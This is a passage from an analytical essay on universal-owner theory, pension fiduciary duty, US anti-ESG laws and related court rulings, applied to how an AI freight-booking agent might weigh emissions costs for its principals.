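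The view also lets trustees weigh values that do outsiders no good. Members might want their fund to favour companies that hire only people of their own religion. Anti-discrimination law may prevent some of this, but the view itself does not rule it out. A trustee who accepts only the values that help outsiders needs another principle for choosing among members' values.

### The freight choice and the firm's values

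Disagreement may not arise for the firm that is shipping goods. Hart and Zingales observe that nobody would stop a company's only shareholder from telling its directors to pursue something besides money. An AI agent with one user is in much the same position as those directors. It can ask the user, who both makes the decision and pays for it. Unlike a pension trustee, it acts for someone who can normally give it new instructions at any time.

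Option B costs 300 dollars more than option A and avoids 5,700 dollars of harm. In Hart and Zingales's model, an owner would choose option B if they gave harm to outsiders a weight above 300/5,700, or about 5 percent. The model's condition about cost still applies, so if the firm could reliably prevent a tonne of emissions elsewhere for 5 dollars, it would do better to book option A and spend 150 dollars preventing the same 30 tonnes.

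The agent should follow the firm's stated policy, or ask if there is none. A large firm may have thousands of shareholders and several managers who disagree, so the agent needs an answer from someone with authority to spend the money, not from a shipping clerk who dislikes pollution.

Asking a manager about emissions may change the answer. Hart and Zingales's theory implies that a manager who has to choose will feel responsible for the emissions, and may then pay to avoid what they would otherwise have ignored. Hart and Zingales cite a field study in which 10 to 25 percent of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might be calling. Some managers would likewise prefer an agent that never raised the subject, which is another reason for the agent to ask once for a standing rule rather than at every booking.

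When the agent cannot get an answer before it has to book, the Law Commission's test would be a sensible guide. A published climate policy, or a record of paying for cleaner freight, would be good reason to think the firm shares the concern. An extra $300 on a $12,000 shipment may be insignificant, but the same choice on 1,000 shipments a year would cost $300,000. The agent should apply the second part of the test to the yearly total, or small costs could add up to a large one that nobody approved.

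An agent with a single user can ask about that user's values, which avoids the problem of a majority spending a minority's money. But this does not protect outsiders whom the user does not care about. An owner who gives harm to others a weight of 3 percent would value the benefit of option B at 171 dollars, so a loyal agent would book option A. The people who bear the damage, many of them not yet born, have no say in the owner's values and cannot pay the firm 300 dollars to choose the cleaner option.

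## The view that owners of the whole market should count outside harms

A delegate may have a reason to prevent harm to outsiders even when the principal cares only about money. Suppose the pension plan that owns shares in a river-polluting chemical company also owns shares in a fishing company downstream. If the plan loses more on the fishing shares than it gains on the chemical shares, it would be better off financially if the dumping stopped. Investors who hold shares in nearly every listed company, known as universal owners, face the same trade-off across thousands of businesses. Some scholars argue that they should press companies to cut such harms, even at a cost to the company that causes them.

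The argument counts harm to others only to the extent that it causes a financial loss in the investor's own portfolio, whatever the beneficiary's values.

### Owning a slice of the economy

Robert Monks and Nell Minow, two American campaigners for shareholders' rights, coined the term "universal owner" in the 1990s, and James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the theory in 2000. Hawley and Williams applied the term to institutions that invest passively, for example through index funds, which buy the shares on a published list. Later writers extended it to any large institution with a diversified portfolio. According to Urwin (2011), universal owners try to improve the prospects of the whole economy as well as their own returns.

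*Universal Ownership*, a 2011 report by the UN-backed investor bodies PRI and UNEP FI, tried to measure the harm. Trucost, an environmental data firm, estimated for the report that human activity did 6.6 trillion dollars of environmental damage in 2008, equal to 11 percent of world output. Greenhouse gases made up 69 percent of the total, assuming each tonne did 85 dollars of damage. The 3,000 largest listed companies caused about a third of the total, or 2.15 trillion dollars. Trucost expected annual damage to reach 28.6 trillion dollars by 2050 if business carried on as usual.

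PRI and UNEP FI argue that diversified investors cannot escape these costs, which return to them as higher taxes, insurance premiums and input prices, and as damage from disasters. For a portfolio tracking a world share index, they estimate the harm at more than half of the companies' earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. They describe those earnings as potentially "at risk", but the figure measures the harm the companies cause. Much of that harm falls on people who own no shares, so the companies would lose half their earnings only if they had to pay for it.

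Their main case study has a similar weakness. Norway's state pension fund lost about 1.4 billion dollars on its stake in BP after the company's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. But an investor who owned only BP shares would also have lost money. The spill is a good reason to check an oil company's safety record, but a prudent trustee would do that anyway. It would support universal-owner theory only if it had also hurt the fund's other holdings.

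### Exxon and Chevron

The legal scholar Madison Condon made the argument more precise in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), with a worked example about BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, set out the figures before disputing them:

- BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 percent.
- Each company's share price falls by 20 percent, and BlackRock's stakes lose 6.3 billion dollars.
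- The world's industrial emissions fall by 1 percent a year, which spares BlackRock's portfolio climate damage worth 9.7 billion dollars today.
- BlackRock comes out 3.4 billion dollars ahead.

In Condon's example, BlackRock acts only in its own financial interest, and everyone outside its portfolio benefits as a by-product. A shareholder who owned only Exxon would lose a fifth of their investment and get nothing in return. The investors therefore disagree about what Exxon should do, even though they all want only money.

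### The freight choice for a diversified investor

The same reasoning applies to the freight choice, in which option B costs the firm 300 dollars more than option A and avoids 5,700 dollars of harm. Suppose the firm is a listed company, and that an investor owns a share *s* of it and the same share of every other listed company. Suppose also that half of the harm, 2,850 dollars, would fall on listed companies. Then

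cost to the investor = 300 × *s*

harm the investor avoids = 2,850 × *s*

The *s* cancels, so the investor prefers option B whether it owns 5 percent of the market or a millionth of it. An investor with 5 percent pays 15 dollars and avoids 142.50 dollars of harm. The preference depends on how widely the investor has spread its money. The size of its stake affects only its influence, since an investor with a millionth of the shares is unlikely to change the firm's policy.

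The assumption that half the harm falls on listed companies is generous, but the investor gains as long as they bear more than 300/5,700 of it, or about 5.3 percent. A user who owns the whole firm and nothing else pays the full 300 dollars. If the world's 8.2 billion people shared the harm equally, this user would avoid less than a ten-thousandth of a cent of it.

### When competitors fill the gap

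Condon's calculation assumes that nobody else emits more when Exxon and Chevron emit less. Kahan and Rock consider this its most serious weakness. The size of the problem depends on how Exxon cuts its emissions. If it sells an oil field, the buyer will probably go on pumping. If it leaves the oil in the ground, rivals can pump more of theirs. A universal owner has no influence over many of those rivals, including Saudi Aramco and about 9,000 independent American producers, who pump 83 percent of US oil. Exxon can avoid being replaced by competitors only if it cuts emissions without reducing output, for example by making its own buildings more efficient.

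By Condon's figures, BlackRock loses money if rivals undo more than 35 percent of the benefit. Kahan and Rock cite a study that put this substitution at around 50 percent, which would reduce the 9.7 billion dollar benefit to 4.85 billion and leave BlackRock 1.45 billion worse off. The study examined limits on drilling on US public land, so the figure for Exxon could be quite different, but 50 percent is high enough that Condon's gain can't be taken for granted.

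Rick Alexander, who founded the campaign group The Shareholder Commons, partly answers this objection. He argues that if a rival wins business from the company that cleaned up, a universal owner probably owns part of the rival too and so recovers some of the lost profit. That protects the investor's returns when the rival is a listed company, but it doesn't help the climate.

This problem affects the freight choice less. If other shippers fill the space the firm gives up on the dirtier service, some of the 30 tonnes will be emitted anyway. But under the assumptions above, cleaner freight costs so little compared with the harm it prevents that the diversified investor still gains unless other shippers undo almost 90 percent of the benefit.

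### What the portfolio leaves out

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, argues that even the largest index fund managers have little influence over emitters and weak reasons to use it. He examined 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad world share index. Companies in which insiders own more than 5 percent of the shares make up two-thirds of the group by value. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, companies in which insiders own more than 20 percent make up 94 percent. A founding family or government with a stake that large can usually ignore an index fund.

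The funds' incentives are weak partly because of where their companies earn revenue. Tallarita traced the revenues of the companies held by BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds, which together manage 1.4 trillion dollars. Only 8 percent came from India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, where 52 percent of the world's people live and much of the climate damage will occur. He estimates that the funds bear less than half the climate cost of a fund spread evenly across the world economy. The fraction depends on disputed estimates of damage by country, and he notes that another set of estimates would make the gap smaller.

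Even within one country, a share portfolio does not reflect everyone's losses. A smallholder in Nigeria cannot move a farm away from a flooding coast the way a multinational can move a factory, and no index fund owns the farm. Kahan and Rock add that companies can pass some of their losses on to customers, for instance when a drought raises food prices. The investor then loses little.

Discounting weakens the theory the most. Most economists who study the question would discount future climate damage at between 1 and 3 percent a year, but stock market investors discount future profits at roughly 7 percent. Tallarita imagines a fund that owns 1 percent of the world economy and could prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2150. In 2023, the fund would pay up to $809 million to prevent that damage at a 2 percent discount rate, but only about $2 million at 7 percent. He concedes that investors might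 discount climate damage at a lower rate than ordinary profits, though he thinks it unlikely.

The discount rate alone can reverse the freight result. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the harm from the dirtier shipment arrives in fifty years. Harm worth 5,700 dollars today at a 2 percent discount rate would then be about 15,300 dollars when it arrives. At 7 percent, the same harm is worth 520 dollars today, and the half that falls on listed companies is worth 260. An investor with a share *s* would pay 300 × *s* to avoid a loss worth 260 × *s*, and so would prefer option A.

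Matt Levine, a financial columnist, replied to an early draft of Tallarita's article that BlackRock will probably do something about the climate if governments won't. That is a fair point, since a weak remedy can be better than none. But Tallarita worries that voters who trust index funds to solve the problem will be less willing to accept the costs of regulation. He does not measure this effect, so his worry is more a reason to avoid overselling investor pressure than a reason to abandon it.

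### Clients who want different things

An asset manager also has many principals, and a cut in emissions can help some while hurting others. Tallarita simulated a measure that would take $1 trillion off the value of oil companies and add $1.2 trillion to the value of all other companies. The market would gain $200 billion, so a universal owner should support the measure. He then calculated the effect on twenty index funds with large holdings in Exxon, all run by BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street, the three largest index managers.

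In the simulation, State Street's S&P 500 fund gained $2.6 billion, but its energy fund lost $4.2 billion. The energy fund lost more, despite holding $25 billion against the other fund's more than $400 billion, because the measure lowered the value of oil companies by about 17 percent and raised the value of other companies by only about 1 percent. Across the simulated funds, State Street's clients lost money overall, although the market gained.

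The result depends heavily on the assumptions. When Tallarita assumed that large companies benefit proportionally less than small ones, most of the twenty funds lost. But under either assumption, State Street's support for the measure would help investors in some of its funds and harm investors in others, and it owes loyalty to both groups. An AI developer whose agents serve both an oil company and a coastal hotel would face a similar conflict if it adopted one policy on emissions for everyone.

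The fund manager's reward is also small. If BlackRock charged 0.1 percent a year, the 3.4 billion dollar gain Condon calculates for its clients would bring the firm 3.4 million dollars a year in fees. Kahan and Rock accept that even small fee increases add up at this scale, and that universal owners have much better incentives than a company's own managers or its undiversified shareholders. They expect universal owners to press for changes that cost the company nothing, since nobody then has to calculate whether the gains elsewhere are large enough. When a change would cost the company money, they predict that fund managers will stay quiet or present the request as good for the company.

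Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, raises similar doubts about whether this kind of stewardship would leave diversified investors better off, and points out that they have other ways to deal with harms between their companies. For example, they could lobby for a carbon tax, which would also apply to the private and state-owned companies that shareholders cannot influence. Universal owners would have the same financial reason to support the tax.

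### Gordon's narrower case

Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, defends a more modest role for large investors, based on systematic risk, which diversification can't remove because it affects the whole market at once. Diversification protects a pension plan if one bank fails through fraud, but not if that failure sets off a financial crisis like the one of 2007 to 2009.

Suppose an activist investor wants a very large bank to take bigger risks to raise its profits. An index fund could sensibly vote against the activist, even if the plan would be profitable for the bank on average, because a failure could damage every other company the fund owns. The fund would only have to vote no, while Condon's BlackRock would have to design a new strategy for Exxon.

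Gordon also answers the common suspicion that investors who own several competitors profit at consumers' expense. An investor with stakes in every airline, for example, profits if they all cut flights and raise fares. But preventing a financial crisis helps employees and consumers as well as shareholders, so the investor's gain does not come at anyone else's expense. The distinction is harder to apply to oil. If large investors press oil companies to produce less, emissions fall but prices rise, and outsiders cannot easily tell which effect the investors wanted.

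Kahan and Rock reply that Gordon's bank must still give up lawful profits for the benefit of other companies. They think this conflicts with company law, under which directors should run each company for all its own shareholders, including those who own nothing else. Gordon (2023) responds by citing *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, in which a parent company made its subsidiary pay large dividends because the parent wanted cash to look for oil elsewhere. The Delaware courts allowed the dividends because every shareholder received a proportionate share. The case suggests that a shareholder may seek something from a company to serve its interests elsewhere. It offers less support for a sacrifice like the one Condon proposed, because Exxon's undiversified shareholders would bear the cost and receive nothing.

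### The case against Meta's directors

James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to turn the theory into a legal duty. Most of Meta's public shareholders are diversified institutions, and McRitchie argued that its directors therefore owed them a duty as owners of the whole market. He said the directors had breached that duty by pursuing profit in ways that harmed the wider economy. He cited press reports that Meta knew Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls, and that it had made Facebook an angrier place in order to keep users engaged. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, holds most of his wealth in its shares, so he had a strong incentive to put its profits first.

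In April 2024, a Delaware court dismissed the claim in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. Laster (2024) held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the specific company the directors serve, a principle he considered so basic that no Delaware court had needed to state it. According to Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*, he wrote that the argument for changing the law had "no chance in this court" because the state supreme court's decisions already relied on the single-company model. No later ruling appears to have altered the decision.

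The judge also objected on practical grounds that McRitchie's theory would give directors with large stakes in their own company a conflict of interest and require courts to decide whether each challenged decision had harmed the economy as a whole. A judge can compare the price of a deal with the market price, but has no similar way to check how a change to Facebook's software affected national output.

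The ruling still lets a company's founders or shareholders write a duty to diversified investors into its charter, the document that sets out its basic rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) welcomes allowing this duty without requiring it, but warns that one small state's company law can advance social goals only to a limited extent. A controlling shareholder like Zuckerberg is unlikely to support such a charter, so the companies that most worry universal owners may be the last to adopt one.

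The decision concerns directors and does not settle what a pension plan may do with its votes. Shareholders may generally vote in their own interest, within limits. A plan could therefore vote its Exxon shares with its other holdings in mind, and could argue that this serves its members financially, as ERISA requires. Its trustees would still need evidence that the plan as a whole would gain, which is hard to produce given the objections about competitors and discounting.

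### Do large owners reduce emissions?

José Azar and colleagues published the best-known evidence in 2021. They found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street focused their private talks on large, high-emitting companies in which they held substantial stakes. Companies in which the three managers owned more shares also later emitted less. This association grew stronger in later years, when the managers were making public environmental commitments.

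This fits universal-owner theory, but it does not show that the managers caused the cuts. Altiorem, an online library of research on sustainable finance, notes that the association could also exist because the managers invest more in companies with low emissions. That is less likely for index funds, which have little freedom to choose their shares, but the companies they own most heavily may still differ from others in ways that affect emissions, such as facing stricter regulation. A company can also lower its own emissions figures by selling a dirty plant, which does not reduce total emissions.

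Even if the managers caused some of the cuts, they may not have acted to protect their portfolios. Dorothy Lund, a legal scholar whom Tallarita discusses, attributes their climate policies to what their clients want. Her explanation fits the managers' voting record better than the portfolio theory does. BlackRock's support for shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters fell from 47 percent in the year to June 2021 to about 4 percent in the year to June 2024, and its exposure to climate damage cannot have fallen that much over the same period.

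BlackRock said many of the newer proposals were too prescriptive or had little economic merit, so part of the drop may reflect worse proposals. Political pressure had also grown, and in late 2024 a group of states sued the three managers under antitrust law. Whatever the causes, an incentive that came from owning the whole market should have been steadier.

### A billion users under one policy

An AI developer, unlike any asset manager, can set one rule for every copy of its agent. Its users might then pool their interests much as shareholders in an index fund do. A user acting alone has no selfish reason to pay 300 dollars for cleaner freight, but each user might gain if a billion others had to pay too.

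The following calculation makes five assumptions:

- A billion users each face the freight choice once, and the policy binds all of them to option B.
- Each user pays the extra 300 dollars personally.
- Each choice avoids 5,700 dollars of harm, however many people make it.
- That harm would have fallen equally on 8.2 billion people, all alive today.
- Nobody else emits more in response.

The users avoid 5.7 trillion dollars of harm. Divided among 8.2 billion people, this is about 695 dollars each, so a user who pays 300 dollars comes out 395 dollars ahead. Users gain as long as there are more than about 430 million of them. The policy has to be binding, because a user who opted out would save 300 dollars and still receive almost all of the benefit.

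Some of these assumptions are doubtful. The EPA's estimate is for one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, but a billion such choices would avoid 30 billion tonnes, roughly four-fifths of what the world emits from fossil fuels in a year. The harm would also be very unequal. One forecast that Tallarita cites is that warming will double productivity in northern Canada by 2200 and cut it by up to 60 percent in parts of Africa and India. A selfish user in northern Canada might want no policy at all. If other shippers undid more than about 57 percent of the benefit, the average user would lose money too.

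The result depends most on the assumption that everyone who suffers is alive today. If only 30 percent of the harm falls on people now living, a figure chosen for illustration, each user pays 300 dollars to avoid about 209 dollars of harm to themselves, a net loss of about 91 dollars. A billion self-interested users would then vote against the policy, even though it prevents nineteen dollars of harm for every dollar it costs.

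Binding more people would solve only part of the problem. If all 8.2 billion people alive had to choose option B once, and each tonne still did the same damage, each person would avoid 1,710 dollars of harm for 300 dollars, so the policy would again be worth its cost. But if option B cost 2,000 dollars more than option A, they would reject it, even though each choice would still prevent 5,700 dollars of harm. The other 3,990 dollars of harm would fall on people not yet born, and combining the interests of everyone alive includes that harm only if the living care about it.

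## State laws that restrict environmental and social investing

On the fifth view, a delegate follows elected lawmakers' decisions about what it may consider. ERISA does not govern state and local pension funds, so each state can set its own rules for the funds that cover teachers, police officers and other public workers. Since 2021, many Republican-led states have used this power to restrict ESG investing. Bond Case Briefs' *Texas and Oklahoma Anti-ESG Laws Defended Amid Attacks* (2024) cites a count of 23 new anti-ESG laws in 2023, but only six in the first part of 2024.

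Some of these laws regulate a public fund's reasons for investing. Others regulate the financial firms that public bodies deal with, or the advice investors receive on voting their shares.

### Financial factors only

The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 3* (2023) lets public pension funds consider only pecuniary factors when they choose investments or vote shares. Its definition of "pecuniary" is close to the one in the Labor Department's 2020 rule, but expressly excludes "the furtherance of any social, political, or ideological interests".

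Suppose a Florida city's pension board is choosing between two equally good bond funds, one of which lends nothing to coal companies. The 2020 federal rule would have let the board choose that fund for the sake of cleaner air if it wrote down its reasons. Florida's rule for pension funds has no such tiebreaker. It also requires pension funds to report every two years on how they vote their shares, and the state's attorney general can sue those that break the rule. The rule does not apply to accounts in which workers choose their own investments.

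According to the Florida Senate, the law also covers the state treasury and local governments' surplus money. Officials who invest treasury money may not subordinate "the interests of the people of this state" to other objectives, and they may consider only financial factors in serving those interests. An official may therefore avoid a bond because floods could keep the borrower from repaying it, but not because the project it funds would flood Floridians' homes.

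### Anti-boycott laws

In 2021, Texas passed the best-known anti-boycott law, Senate Bill 13 (*An Act relating to state contracts with and investments in certain companies*). It targets financial companies that "boycott" the fossil fuel industry. A bank boycotts an oil producer if it refuses to deal with the producer, or takes any other action "intended to penalize" it, because the producer is in the oil business and has not promised to do more than environmental law requires. A bank that acted for an "ordinary business purpose" has a defence.

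The law works in stages:

1. The comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, lists the companies that boycott. A company that does not answer a request for written verification within 60 days goes on the list by presumption.
2. Six state funds, including the teachers' pension fund, warn any listed company whose shares they own. The company has 90 days to stop.
3. If it continues, the funds must normally sell half of those shares within 180 days of the warning and the rest within 360 days. They may keep shares they hold through outside investment funds.

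A separate provision covers purchases by Texas public bodies. If a contract is worth $100,000 or more and the company has at least ten employees, the company must promise in the contract not to boycott energy companies.

A pension fund can opt out if it decides that a requirement conflicts with its fiduciary duty. It can also stop selling if "clear and convincing evidence" shows that selling would lose money. But the law bars the fund's members from suing over its decisions and makes anyone who tries pay the other side's legal costs, so members depend on the fund's managers to invoke the duty.

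Florida's rule covers a public fund's reasons for investing. The Texas rule also depends on how a bank treats other clients, so a manager could earn high returns for Texas teachers and still be put on the list. Florida bars school districts and state universities from favouring vendors because of their social, political or ideological interests, while Texas requires its public bodies to ask vendors about a boycott.

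In *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law*, Duckworth, Huber and Pierce call Senate Bill 13 a model and catalyst for laws in other states. Oklahoma passed a nearly identical law in 2022.

### Laws on proxy advisers

Morgan Lewis describes several ways states regulate proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote their shares. Texas and Kentucky require an adviser to disclose when its advice is not solely in shareholders' financial interest, a category that can include advice to vote against a company's board. Indiana, Kansas and Oklahoma require disclosures when an adviser opposes management, whether or not it has a written financial analysis. Tennessee requires advisers to its public funds to base their recommendations on financial factors.

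Indiana's approach is a poor way to detect political advice, because it requires the disclosure from an adviser that opposes a chief executive's pay as a waste of shareholders' money but not from one that supports management for political reasons. Courts have blocked Texas, Kansas and Indiana from applying their laws to the parties that challenged them.

A well-targeted disclosure rule is a mild restriction. An AI agent under a rule like Texas's could still recommend cleaner freight, but it would have to tell the firm that its reason was not financial.

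### The case for the laws

Supporters argue that elected lawmakers should decide how the state uses public money. The sponsors of Senate Bill 13 wrote in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2021) that oil and gas make up nearly a third of the Texas economy and fund more than 10 percent of the state's budget. They argued that energy will become less affordable and less secure if banks deny oil and gas companies capital. On this view, Texas has no reason to give public business to firms that are damaging its main industry. The bill had wide support, with final votes of 28 to 3 in the Senate and 121 to 26 in the House.

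They also object to letting a few asset managers set energy policy. The largest managers vote shares that belong to millions of savers, most of whom have never said what they think about oil. If those managers press oil companies to produce less, they affect what everyone pays for fuel, and voters cannot remove them. Glenn Hegar, then the Texas comptroller, complained that financial companies were using their influence to push a social and political agenda, Texas Public Radio (2022) reported. In August 2022 he put ten firms, including BlackRock, on the list.

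This objection should also worry people who want strong climate policy, because the public had no more say in BlackRock's later retreat from environmental and social proposals than in its earlier support for them.

The sponsors' third argument is that managers who follow political trends betray workers and retirees. That is a good reason for a pecuniary-only law but a weak one for an anti-boycott law, because a thriving oil industry, like clean air, is a collateral benefit to a retired teacher.

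The argument from democracy is strongest for money the state spends on its own needs, such as a contract for office equipment. Pension money is different because the state holds it for workers who have already earned it. Taxpayers have a stake in a plan that promises set pensions because they may have to cover a shortfall. That gives them a reason to want good returns, but not to favour an industry.

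### Senate Bill 13 in federal court

The American Sustainable Business Council sued Texas in 2024. Two of its members, Etho Capital and Sphere, ran funds that the comptroller had blacklisted.

In *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, Judge Alan Albright of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas struck down the law in a ruling filed on 4 February 2026. He held that it violated the First Amendment because it could punish a large amount of protected speech. The law's phrase "any action that is intended to penalize" could cover a company that spoke about the dangers of fossil fuels or joined a climate march, as Etho had done in 2019.

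Albright also found the law too vague for companies to know how to comply. The comptroller had listed firms that gave ordinary business reasons for their decisions, without explaining why he rejected those reasons. He had also said publicly that firms could get off the list by leaving associations that promote sustainable investing.

Texas asked Albright to suspend his order during its appeal. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hancock*, the state argued that it was acting as a market participant choosing where to put its money, not regulating private conduct. Albright refused the request in April.

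On 29 May the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reinstated the law while the appeal continues. Its one-sentence order in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026) gives no reasons. Judge James Ho wrote in a separate opinion that the law "is about spending, not speech". He compared it to federal laws that withhold public money from institutions that discriminate. He argued that investment decisions do not in themselves express a view, and that firms on the list remain free to say what they like.

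Morgan Lewis attributes this reasoning to the whole court, but Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026) reports that neither of the other two judges, both Democratic appointees, joined Ho's opinion. His argument is persuasive as applied to a bank that refuses to lend to oil producers, but less so as applied to the words that troubled Albright, because marching in a climate protest is not an investment decision. The appeals court could resolve this problem by reading those words narrowly.

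Latham & Watkins' *Fifth Circuit Grants Stay of Injunction Blocking the Anti-ESG “Boycott Law”* (2026) notes that the stay does not decide whether the law is constitutional. The Texas attorney general indicated on 3 June that his office would resume enforcing the law. The appeal still appears to be undecided.

### The Oklahoma ruling

The Texas case concerns the rights of financial firms, while a case in Oklahoma raised the question of loyalty to pensioners. Don Keenan, a retired state employee, sued in 2023 to stop state treasurer Todd Russ from applying Oklahoma's anti-boycott law to the Oklahoma Public Employees Retirement System (OPERS).

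The OPERS board had already declined to drop its blacklisted managers. It estimated that the changes would cost $9.7 million in commissions, taxes and fees. Russ wrote to the board that it had broken the law's "letter and spirit" and should choose again. He thought better performance and lower fees could offset the cost of switching. In one fund, he said, savings would cover a $575,000 cost in six years.

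On 7 April 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled for Keenan, who had died while the appeal was pending. The vote was 5 to 3, according to NonDoc's *Energy Discrimination Elimination Act*. The opinion, in FindLaw's *Keenan v. Russ*, relies on a clause in the state constitution. The clause requires public pension money to be invested "for the exclusive purpose" of paying benefits and running the system, and forbids diverting it "to any other purposes".

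Russ had told the court that the law was meant both to protect retirees, by having their money invested for financial reasons alone, and to stop financial companies from discriminating against energy companies. The court concluded that the law gave OPERS a "dual purpose" when the constitution allowed only one.

Russ replied that the money would still be available to pay pensions after OPERS changed managers, and that the law let OPERS opt out if divestment would breach its fiduciary duty. The judges accepted that fiduciary duty came first under the law. But OPERS had to divest whenever doing so would not breach that duty, so the aim of protecting energy companies would still influence its choices. The constitution's exclusive purpose extends to "investment management", which the court took to cover the board's decisions as well as what happens to the money afterwards.

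The law thus worked like a compulsory tiebreaker in favour of the oil industry, because OPERS had to reject blacklisted managers even when they were financially acceptable. A strict sole-interest rule forbids such a tiebreaker whatever its second purpose, even if members lose no money. The court did not need to decide whether Russ or the board was right about the costs.

The Oklahoma Supreme Court struck down a law meant to help oil companies by applying the duty of loyalty, the same rule that opponents of ESG investing have long used against trustees who want cleaner air. Tim Hill, who heads a group that opposes politics in pension investing, welcomed the decision in OK Energy Today's *Supreme Court rules anti-ESG law is unconstitutional* (2026) because pension funds should not operate "in service of political objectives". In *Cutting off the fiscal nose*, Backer asks whether anti-ESG laws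 are simply ESG with a different ideology. The Oklahoma ruling suggests that anti-boycott laws are, at least under the duty of loyalty.

The reasoning is also a problem for supporters of the federal tiebreaker. If a harmless second purpose violates Oklahoma's "exclusive purpose" clause, it may also violate the similar wording in ERISA. Supporters can answer that the 2022 federal rule permits a committee to consider collateral benefits, while Oklahoma ordered its pension fund to pursue one, although a strict sole-interest rule would forbid both.

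Only one of the three dissents addressed the main question. It pointed out that the constitution requires pension money to be invested "as provided for by law", and argued that this lets the legislature decide which investments to allow. Another said that Keenan had sued the wrong official, because the treasurer could ask OPERS to reconsider but could not make it divest. The third would have ended the case because Keenan had died.

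The first dissent is right that legislatures must be able to regulate pension investing. A law requiring diversification, for example, is clearly valid. But diversification protects members, and the majority allowed statutes that make the exclusive purpose more effective. A law like Florida's, which limits investment decisions to pecuniary factors, would probably pass that test.

The ruling applies to OPERS, though the constitutional clause covers every retirement system that an Oklahoma state agency runs. The ruling has less force in states where the duty of loyalty is only in a statute, because a legislature can amend or override its own statutes. Oklahoma's lawmakers would have to ask voters to change the constitution.

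### What the laws cost

*Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) studies how the Texas laws affected towns and school districts that borrow by issuing bonds. Banks called underwriters buy new bonds and sell them to investors. After Senate Bill 13 and a similar law protecting the gun industry took effect in September 2021, five of the largest underwriters left the Texas market. Garrett says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Texas Fought Against ESG. Here's What It Cost* that they had handled about 35 percent of the market's debt.

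Local governments tend to use the same underwriters repeatedly, so the economists could compare borrowers that had relied heavily on the five banks with those that had not, before and after the laws took effect. They also compared these borrowers with similar ones in other states to check whether something else had raised costs at the same time.

Borrowers that had raised most of their money through the five banks paid up to 0.41 percentage points more in interest, or up to 410,000 dollars a year on a bond issue of 100 million dollars. When borrowers held auctions, fewer banks bid and the winning rates were higher. Garrett and Ivanov estimate that Texas borrowers will pay 300 to 500 million dollars in extra interest, over the life of the bonds, on the 31.8 billion dollars they borrowed in the first eight months.

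This is good evidence that the laws raised borrowing costs at first, though the effect may have shrunk since, as other banks moved in. The study doesn't show how much of the increase came from Senate Bill 13, because both laws took effect on the same day and the gun law seems to have been the main reason four of the banks left. It measures the cost to borrowers, not to pension funds.

Later estimates for other states are weaker evidence. 3BL Media's *New Research Shows Legislation To Boycott ESG May Cost State Taxpayers* puts the possible cost in six states, including Florida and Kentucky, at 264 to 708 million dollars for a year's borrowing. That analysis extrapolated from Texas to states where similar laws were new or still under debate. According to ImpactAlpha's *The billion-dollar cost to the ESG culture wars*, the Sunrise Project commissioned it for As You Sow and Ceres, which both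 promote sustainable investing. Backer also discusses a study by Roach and Burdina of what Oklahoma's law costs local governments.

A defender of the Texas laws can reply that even 500 million dollars is a small price for protecting an industry that supplies nearly a third of the state's economy. That defense would need evidence that the laws led banks to lend more to oil companies, or on better terms, which Garrett and Ivanov did not measure. Even with such evidence, the objection about pensions would remain, because retirees have no obligation to subsidize the oil industry.

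### The antitrust suit

States have also tried to restrain asset managers under antitrust law. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in a federal court in Texas. The states claim that the three managers bought large stakes in competing coal companies and used those stakes to press the companies to produce less, which raised coal and electricity prices. The managers deny the claims.

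The suit treats the universal owner's strategy as harmful collusion. If every coal company cuts output under pressure from the same shareholders, emissions fall but prices rise. A court would therefore have to consider what the managers asked for and why, as well as what happened to output.

In August 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the managers had conspired.

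An AI developer could face a similar claim. If its agents arranged freight for most companies in an industry and all avoided the same carriers, those carriers might allege a group boycott. A developer that set this policy alone would have a better defence than one that agreed it with its customers, because much of antitrust law concerns agreements.

### Legislating for AI agents

Applied to AI, this view would let a legislature decide what an agent may consider. One state could forbid agents that buy for public bodies from considering emissions, and another could require them to. Pension law already varies between states. In 2021 Maine directed its public pension fund to sell its fossil fuel holdings, subject to its fiduciary duties, while Texas was ordering its funds to sell shares in banks that shunned fossil fuels. An agent that served public bodies in both states would need to know which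 state's rules applied to each purchase.

The federal government has already used its buying power to influence AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

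The order resembles an anti-boycott law because it attaches conditions to public contracts, but it governs a model's outputs, while Senate Bill 13 concerns how a vendor treats other companies. The order also does not address loyalty, so a model could answer every question neutrally and still book freight with a carrier that pays its developer a commission. It is also unclear whether the order treats a built-in preference for lower emissions as an ideological judgment. It would be safer for an agency to openly tell its agent to prefer cleaner freight, because the judgment would then come from the user.

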